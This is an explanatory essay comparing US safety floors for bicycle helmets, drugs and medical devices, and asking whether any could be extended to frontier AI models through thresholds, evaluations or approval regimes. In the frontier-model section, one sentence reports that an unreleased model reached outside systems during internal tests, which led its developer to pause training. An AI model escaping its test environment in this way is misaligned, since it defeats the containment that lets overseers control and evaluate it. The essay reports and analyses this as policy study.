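# Product-safety floors in US federal law for drugs, vehicles and electrical devices, and whether they can be extended to frontier AI

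## What a product-safety floor is

A product-safety floor is a legal minimum of safety that a product must meet, above which its maker may design it freely. US federal law sets floors for drugs, medical devices, motor vehicles and many household goods, but in different ways. A drug company needs the government's permission before it sells a new drug, while a carmaker certifies that its own cars comply and the government checks afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, AI companies and advocacy groups proposed rules for the most capable AI models, some of which closely resemble these older arrangements. Which of the existing methods, if any, could be extended to AI depends a good deal on how each one works.

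### The bicycle helmet

Bicycle helmets sold in the United States must meet a standard written by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for most household and sporting goods. CPSC's business guide *Bicycle Helmets* describes four tests. The helmet must leave the rider's side vision clear, stay on the head in a fall, have straps that don't stretch too far, and soften a blow.

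In the impact test, a technician fixes the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it about 2 meters onto a flat anvil, which it hits at about 6.2 meters per second. The technician also drops helmets from about 1.2 meters onto a rounded anvil and one shaped like a curb. A helmet fails if peak acceleration exceeds 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) on any drop. The maker needs at least eight samples of each size: two at room temperature, two cold, two heated to around 50°C and two soaked in water. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a helmet fails if testers can produce a failure with any permitted combination of impact site, anvil and conditioning, and the Commission commits to looking for the worst combination.

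The maker decides nearly everything else. Foam, shell, vents, weight and price are all open, and a company that found a way to pass with cork could sell cork helmets. The maker also certifies its own product. It attaches a label declaring that the helmet complies, backs the label with a reasonable testing program, and keeps the test records for at least three years so that Commission staff can have them within 48 hours of asking. (None of this amounts to a promise of safety. Every helmet must carry a warning that no helmet can protect against all possible impacts.)

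### Performance standards and design standards

The 300 g limit is a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve in a stated test but not how the maker achieves it. A design standard sets how the product must be built, such as the thickness and type of the foam. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a Harvard workshop with officials from a dozen government agencies, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. In its example, one rule might require a railroad to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while another could require it to keep them three feet from the rails. Both rules specify a result, but the three-foot rule leaves much less room for dispute and gives the railroad much less choice.

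The helmet standard itself contains rules at different points on that spectrum. A knob on the outside may stick out more than 7 millimeters if it breaks away or collapses when struck, which is a performance rule. Nothing on the inside may stick out more than 2 millimeters, however soft it is, which seems much more like a design rule.

So a rule's label is a poor guide to how much freedom the maker keeps. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the White House Office of Management and Budget as calling it "misleading and inappropriate" to speak of a performance standard when a maker has only one feasible way to meet it. Congress still chose performance standards for consumer products in general. Under the U.S. Code, a CPSC safety standard may contain only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions.

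Performance standards depend on someone being able to measure the performance. Participants in a workshop described by Coglianese and colleagues saw little difficulty where an inspector can monitor a smokestack continuously. But regulators can't wait for enough nuclear accidents or oil spills to measure, so they have to rely on predictions. The workshop report suggests that design standards might do better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. The participants were experienced officials and scholars, but they acknowledged that little empirical research had compared the two kinds of standard. Still, the need to rely on predictions matters for AI, where legislators worry most about rare and very large harms and no one has yet found a design that reliably prevents them.

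### Four ways to secure a minimum

*Premarket approval* is the strictest kind of floor. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether to allow that step. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs.) Their definition requires both parts, whereas many laws require tests or a license without making the license depend on the test results. When approval does depend on the results, the regulator can shape how firms test, because a firm whose tests are inadequate cannot sell its product.

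Under *self-certification*, a federal agency writes the standard, the maker tests its product and declares that it complies, and the government checks afterwards. Cars and helmets are regulated this way. The vehicle chapter of the U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for performance. Section 30111 also requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". Objective terms matter because a company that certifies itself has to be able to find out, before it sells anything, whether the government's test would give the same result as its own.

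In *third-party certification*, an outside laboratory tests the product against a standard, usually one written by a private body, and lets the maker use its mark. Congress requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule whenever the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. Congress can also turn a private, voluntary standard into law, as it did in 1990 with a laboratory's safety standard for garage door openers.

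*Correction after sale* doesn't require a standard set in advance. Either an agency or the maker starts a recall to repair, replace or withdraw products already sold, or an injured person sues and a court decides whether the product was defective. In the vehicle chapter of the U.S. Code, Congress even provided for the recall duties of a bankrupt manufacturer. The prospect of paying for a failure gives makers a reason to take care beforehand, but they have to guess what a court will later consider careful enough.

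| | Who writes the standard | Who tests | When the government can say no | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (new drugs) | The agency decides what evidence it needs | The maker, under the agency's rules | Before sale | The agency changes the label or takes the product off the market |
| Federal standard with self-certification (cars, bicycle helmets) | The agency | The maker; the agency may test later | After the product reaches the market | Recall and penalties |
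| Private standard with third-party certification (many electrical devices) | A private standards body | An outside laboratory | Where a law or local code requires the standard or the mark | The laboratory withdraws its mark; a recall may follow |
| Recall and lawsuit alone | Nobody in advance | Nobody has to | After a defect or an injury comes to light | Repair, refund, withdrawal or damages |

Most products are subject to several of these at once. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug. A carmaker whose car passes every federal test can still lose in court, because Congress provided that compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law under which injured people sue. Whether a state may demand more than the federal minimum depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and Congress has set different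 preemption rules for different products.

### How a statute turns into a test

Congress seldom sets the numerical limits used in safety tests. It identifies the problem in a statute and authorizes an agency to work out the details in a rule. Under section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Congress added more steps for many consumer products. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* requires the CPSC to describe the reasonable alternatives to its proposal and their potential costs and benefits. A final rule binds companies much as a statute does.

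Companies and other affected people can then challenge the rule in court. Judges can set it aside if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, did not follow the required procedure, or gave reasons and evidence that do not support the rule, but they do not redesign the test. An agency therefore writes a safety standard with a future lawsuit in mind, and it needs a record of evidence for each number.

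Setting a floor takes time. Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act in 1994. CPSC published its proposal, *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1995), in December 1995 and gave the public about 75 days to comment. It published the final rule, *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), on March 10, 1998. According to the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard*, the Commission has modified the rule only once since, with a letter to manufacturers about how to read the wording on projections.

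The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use the same section 553 procedure at a very different speed. It would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue the first rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with a House committee in mid-September.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

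A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, if they are designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same definition.

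The CPSC decides whether something is a bicycle helmet by looking at what the seller markets it for. A frontier model has no single purpose, so legislators define it by the amount of computation used to train it, as a proxy for what it might be able to do.

Many developers of these models already publish a safety framework, which describes the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the first framework to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published one.

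A developer usually starts by naming a dangerous capability and describing the level at which it would become a serious problem. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for instance, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It promises to tighten security around the model and strengthen safeguards against misuse if the model gets near the threshold. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

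*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader often could not tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Some revision is healthy in a field that moves this fast, but ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, accuses each of the three leading developers in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* of having walked back or worked around its own commitments.

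However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. The pause looks costly, and no federal standard required it. But OpenAI was free to decide otherwise, and it was rewriting its safety rules at the same time.

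SB 53 has made part of this compulsory. Large developers must now write, publish and comply with a framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet these duties. But the law lets each developer define its own thresholds. This fits what Coglianese, in a presentation on regulatory design, calls "management-based" regulation, in which the government orders a firm to take steps against a broad problem without specifying the result. An equivalent helmet law would let each maker choose its own limit on the force to the head, such as 300 g or 600 g, and require the maker to publish that limit and comply with it.

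An AI safety floor like the one for helmets would need a minimum that the developer cannot rewrite. Each of the four ways of securing that minimum would require something different. For premarket approval, an agency would need test evidence good enough to justify approving or rejecting a model. Self-certification would need a test about as definite as dropping a helmet onto an anvil. Third-party certification would need competent laboratories that developers do not control, and a standard for them to apply. Recalls and lawsuits come after a failure, so they would work only if someone could still withdraw the model and the harm were small enough for a court to remedy.

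## Drugs: approval before sale

Federal law bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for that drug is in effect (govinfo, *§ 355. New drugs*). Congress built this system through three laws over 56 years, passing the second and third after drugs had killed or maimed people.

### From honest labels to proof of effect

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 outlawed adulterated and mislabeled medicines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). The Act didn't require companies to test drugs or get permission to sell them. By the 1930s the FDA had collected enough harmful or worthless products that were legal to sell to fill an exhibition. *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists some of them: Banbar, a worthless diabetes cure; an eyelash dye that blinded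 at least one woman; and Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. A bill to replace the 1906 Act nevertheless stalled in Congress for five years.

Then came Elixir Sulfanilamide. Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted a liquid. As Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, tells the story, the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead. (An FDA timeline gives 107 deaths.)

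Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the rest. They questioned some 200 salesmen and, with state and local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because it was misbranded, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency could not have charged the company with anything.

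The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA issued an order against it (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). The normal wait was 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. If a reviewer fell behind, drugs could therefore go on sale by default, and the workload was heavy. FDA's *Part III* counts 13,000 applications by 1962. The Act also did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked.

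Thalidomide showed how fragile the 1938 procedure was, since it kept the drug off the US market only because one official kept objecting. Thalidomide was a sedative sold widely in Europe, where it caused thousands of severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the US application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time.

Congress reversed the default in October 1962, when both houses unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A new drug now needed explicit approval from the FDA, which had 180 days to evaluate each application. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report serious side effects once it was on sale. Other changes listed by the FDA include informed consent from people in trials, power to set manufacturing rules, and a review of whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By the FDA's account,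 applications soon ran to perhaps hundreds of volumes.

### How a drug gets through

Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. After studies in the laboratory and in animals, it files an investigational new drug application, which asks the FDA for permission to test the pill in people. The trial may start 30 days later unless the agency puts it on hold. (A little of the 1938 system survives here, since silence still lets the trial begin.)

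Human testing normally has three phases. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy, to see how the body handles it and look for basic toxicity. In Phase II, they give it to as many as a few hundred people with high blood pressure to find a dose and get a first idea of whether the drug works. Phase III involves several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence on which the FDA bases its decision.

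Congress requires a company to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. This is a standard of proof, not a single limit that the FDA can apply to every drug, like the 300 g limit for bicycle helmets. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft FDA guide for companies, reproduces the statutory definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and those investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will do what its label says when patients take it as directed. The company and the agency then work out what that means for the particular drug. The draft urges companies to discuss their plans with the agency early, and no later than the end of Phase II.

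The "well-controlled" requirement matters because blood pressure goes up and down by itself, and may well fall as a patient gets used to having it measured. The researchers therefore randomly assign patients to the new pill or to a placebo or existing drug, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. They also choose the main outcome and the statistical analysis before seeing the results. A common threshold is a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which means that a drug with no effect would pass by luck about once in 40 trials.

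Even then, the effect has to be large enough to matter to patients, because a very large trial can detect a drop in blood pressure that is too small to benefit them. The FDA will also reject evidence from a trial that looks sound on paper if the researchers ran it badly. In one of the draft's examples, a drug's side effects reveal which patients are taking it, and the main outcome is how far they can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they are on the real drug may walk farther because they try harder.

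Our company must also settle whether lowering blood pressure benefits patients, who mostly can't feel the difference. Lower blood pressure matters because it predicts fewer strokes and heart attacks. This makes it a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA accepts well-validated surrogates for ordinary approval. For some serious conditions, it also grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, usually followed by a trial to confirm that benefit. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* dates accelerated approval to 1992.

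The company then submits a new drug application containing the trial reports, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The statute still gives the FDA 180 days to review it, but the agency now usually aims to complete a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in six, after an initial 60-day check.

Once FDA reviewers accept that a drug works, they must still decide whether it is safe. All drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks when patients use the drug as labeled. A risk of liver damage that doctors would tolerate in a drug for a lethal cancer could easily prevent approval of a blood-pressure pill. The safety floor therefore depends on the disease, the alternative treatments, and how sure the reviewers are about the benefit.

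Approval also covers manufacturing. The 1962 law allowed the FDA to set rules for how companies make drugs, and FDA inspectors visit factories. The Elixir shows why this matters, since Massengill dissolved a good drug in a poisonous solvent.

After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the agency can require it to run more studies. Patients can also sue under state law over inadequate warnings. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company has another reason to behave well, because its profits depend on newer drugs that the same agency has yet to approve.

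### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Drugs need monitoring after approval partly because trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes some serious harm in a fraction *p* of patients. The probability that none of the *n* patients in its trials suffers that harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

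If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm is probably below 1 in 1,000, because any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. If a million people go on to take the drug, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means nearly 1,000 injuries. A harm that strikes 1 patient in 10,000 would not appear at all in about 74% of 3,000-patient programs.

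Many programs are smaller than that. For long-term drugs for conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA's draft refers companies to E1A, an international guideline from 1995. E1A suggests that about 1,500 people should take the drug in total, but only 100 of them need to take it for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious event, the rule of three excludes only one-year rates above about 3%.

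The rule also assumes that doctors would recognize a case if they saw one. That is reasonable for a strange rash, but heart attacks also happen without the drug, especially to people with high blood pressure. To find out whether a pill causes a few extra ones, researchers have to compare rates between groups, which requires far more patients. They often know where to look for harm, which helps. Carpenter and Ezell mention the liver, which processes many drugs and which toxicologists have studied intensively.

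Trials before approval miss some risks. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues followed all 560 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. For 130 of them (23%), the agency had withdrawn the drug, added its most prominent warning or issued a safety communication by the end of 2024. The median follow-up was about 12 years. These actions show that the agency learned something after approval that it thought doctors or patients needed to know. They don't show that the approvals were mistakes, since a drug with a warning may still be well worth taking.

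In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies after approval. Among drugs that drew a safety action within five years, the median time to the first action then fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But after adjusting for the drugs' characteristics, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action across all drugs. The ideal result is hard to define, because better surveillance finds more problems while better screening leaves fewer to find.

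Companies have often been slow to do the follow-up work. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) examined the 85 follow-up studies attached to the 20 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments, or 31%, and had submitted results for eight more. The drugs that went through expedited review had less evidence to begin with, since their main trials had given the drug to a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for drugs on the standard track.

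That was one year's drugs, and newer figures are better. *Majority of applicants complied with postmarketing requirements, commitments*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers the studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2017. Six years later, companies had fulfilled 51% of them and the agency had released companies from another 21%. RAPS also reported on an analysis of 88 follow-up trials, which found that sponsors had completed 76 by the end of 2023. Still, the FDA seems to have more leverage before approval, when a company can't sell the drug without finishing its trial. Once the drug is approved, the company already has the revenue, and an unwelcome result could only reduce it.

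### What approval costs

Sam Peltzman, an economist, made the classic case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 41 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found few signs that the missing drugs were mostly useless. He estimated that, overall, the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

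It is hard to tell how much of the decline in new drugs was caused by the American law. Thalidomide frightened doctors and companies as well as legislators, and drug discovery may have been getting harder anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between the early and the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So something other than the American law contributed to the decline, though the law probably made it worse.

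In 1962 Congress ordered a review of older drugs, and by 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, so Peltzman's view that the market already removed useless drugs now looks harder to defend.

Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The Out of Control essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took much longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Citing unnamed experts, the essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays.

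The delay was real, but the death toll is less certain because it depends on how many heart patients would have received the drugs. The large trials showing that beta blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack did not appear until the early 1980s. Another beta blocker, practolol, supports the case for approval before sale. It was sold in Britain from 1970 and turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdominal linings. The FDA never approved it.

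The essay's underlying argument doesn't depend on the count. Officials have to answer for the identifiable victims of a bad drug the FDA approves, but people who die because it delayed a good one mostly never learn that anything could have saved them. An agency that responds to blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but by itself it doesn't show how far the agency ends up from the right balance.

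The essay quotes a figure of 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, but the FDA's review takes only about one of those years. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main costs of approval come from the experiments that companies must run beforehand. Faster paperwork helps, but big savings would have to come from asking for less evidence.

In 1992, Congress sought to speed up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that the earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than 56,000 years, even when they conservatively attributed to the program all the harm from drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimated gains depend on an economic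 model that converts sales into health, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but even the lowest estimate of the gains is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm.

However, deadlines also seem to have caused safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute group. Withdrawals are rare, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to nearly 28, and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. If the effect is real, it would be a reason to hire enough reviewers and give them enough time, rather than to go back to slow reviews.

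*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strong the evidence for a drug should be before the agency approves it. It uses data on how much death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, then finds the significance level that minimizes the expected total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The results depend on the estimates of harm, and reasonable people could choose different ones. But the same threshold is unlikely to suit both diseases, so the usual one is probably too strict for some drugs and too lax for others.

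### One trial instead of two

For decades the FDA took the plural "investigations" in the 1962 law to require at least two trials. Since 1997 Congress has expressly allowed it to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its biologics center, announced that one trial would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) says that a pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million, and that companies now have better ways than a repeat trial to show that a drug works.

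They accept that requiring two trials makes an ineffective drug less likely to pass by chance. A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000. But they dispute the relevance of this calculation, because companies seldom test inert substances any more. Companies usually know what a drug does in the body and can see its effects on blood tests and other measurements.

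How much a second trial adds depends on how likely the drug was to work before the first. Take 1,000 candidates, of which 100 work, and suppose that a trial passes a working drug 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. After one trial, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so about a fifth of the successes are false. A second trial leaves fewer than one useless drug on average, but it also loses nine of the good ones. If 500 of the 1,000 work instead, one trial passes 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, and fewer than 3% of the successes are false. Prasad and Makary in effect argue that drug development has moved toward the second case.

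For some drugs it clearly has. The two officials' example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death statistics. But imatinib is about the most favorable example available. A second trial is most useful for a drug with a modest effect and a poorly understood mechanism, and the officials say that the FDA may still ask for more than one trial for such drugs.

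The policy also changes less than the announcement implied. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that the FDA had approved around 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years on a single study. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, supported the change and expected it to matter mainly for common diseases, since the agency already accepted single trials for cancers and rare diseases. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *It’s Official* reported that at least one high-ranking official had already left because of the dispute.

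The June 2026 draft guidance is more qualified than the February article. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads it as making one trial, formerly the exception, the default. But under the draft, a company with one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence, normally from other well-controlled trials, or a "highly persuasive" result on an outcome such as death or irreversible illness. The 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, while a looser one may do if the disease is deadly and has no treatment, as Isakov and colleagues' results suggest.

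The draft also says that two different trials can be more convincing than two identical ones, because identical trials may share a flaw. The 6-in-10,000 figure assumes that chance is the only source of error. The argument about false positives also leaves out safety. The draft acknowledges that a single trial may be large enough to show that a drug works but include too few patients, for too short a time, to show that it is safe. By the rule of three, a company that halves the number of patients doubles the rate of harm it could miss.

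Other changes have gone in the same direction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a route to approval that the FDA proposed in February 2026 for treatments designed for very small numbers of patients with a known genetic fault. Makary, who became FDA commissioner in April 2025, offered one-month reviews for drugs that serve "national interests" and told staff to use AI in their work.

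Prasad and Makary argued that reviewers with one trial to read instead of two could examine it more closely, but that depends on having enough reviewers. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported that by December 1 the agency was again under an acting commissioner, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one before the end of President Trump's term.

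## Medical devices: scrutiny scaled to risk

Before 1976, an American company could sell an artificial heart valve without FDA approval. The 1938 Act covered medical devices, but it only let the agency act against adulterated or misbranded ones already on sale. In 1970 a government committee searched ten years of medical literature and linked devices to about 10,000 injuries and 731 deaths, most of the deaths involving heart valves. By 1974, about two million American women had received the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. It caused serious pelvic infections and infected miscarriages, some of them fatal.

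Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which required the FDA to sort devices by risk and scrutinize the riskier ones more closely. Congress didn't simply copy the drug system, because a rule strict enough for heart valves would be far too strict for tongue depressors. The FDA now applies the same law to AI software with a medical purpose, so some AI products already have to meet a federal safety floor.

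### Three classes and three routes

Class I contains the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages. Their makers must register with the FDA, label them accurately and report serious problems, but most need no review before sale. Class II includes infusion pumps and most software that reads medical images. These devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III includes devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life or could do serious harm, and for which the controls in Classes I and II are not enough.

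Congress originally expected the FDA to write a mandatory performance standard for each type of Class II device. There were hundreds of types, and in 14 years the agency finished almost none of the standards. In 1990 Congress gave up on the idea and substituted special controls, which are more flexible. (This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an agency will write a detailed performance standard for each use of AI.)

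Class III devices normally need *premarket approval*, which resembles drug approval and usually requires a clinical trial. Most Class II devices that need review get *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market, and has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Laboratory tests are often enough. In 1996 the Supreme Court put the average FDA review at 1,200 hours for an approval and 20 hours for a clearance.

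A device with no predicate falls into Class III automatically, however harmless it is. So in 1997 Congress created the *De Novo* route, which lets the maker of a new low-to-moderate-risk device ask the FDA to put it in Class I or II. In 2018 this route was used for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the picture. Its maker tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, and it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. The FDA wrote special controls for this type of device, and makers of similar devices could then use IDx-DR as a predicate.

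### How far equivalence can stretch

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to 1976. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. The ASR XL went on sale in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. Its ancestry covered 95 devices over about five decades, going back to early metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. Each comparison may have looked reasonable, but the process never required anyone to test the final combination of parts in patients. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Around 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR hip.

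Defenders of clearance can fairly answer that this hip should have gone through full approval. Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, but Congress had let device types from before 1976 keep using clearance until the FDA called for full applications. The FDA did not do so for these hips until 2016. Defenders also argue that clearance seldom goes badly wrong. Ralph Hall, a law professor, found that fewer than 0.5% of the clearances he examined from 2005 to 2009 led to a recall in the most serious category. Critics cite Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, who found that 80 of 113 such recalls in those years involved cleared devices and 21 involved approved ones. But cleared devices vastly outnumber approved ones, so that count is little help in comparing their risks.

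Hall's figure has its own weakness, since many cleared devices could hardly kill anyone even if they failed. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that a process based on comparison could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. Clearance seems sensible for a small change to a device that doctors understand well, but it is much weaker when small changes accumulate and nobody checks their combined effect.

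That weakness matters for AI because nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through clearance. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list in September 2026: 1,553 clearances, 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. Most of the software does one narrow job with images. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports a study of 1,430 entries, of which radiology reviewers had handled 76.5%.

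### Software that changes after clearance

A maker ordinarily needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of a machine-learning product may want to retrain it every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, stating what they will change and what test results would be acceptable. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should also describe the methods for developing and testing the changes, and their likely impact on the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several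 years before Congress expressly authorized them.

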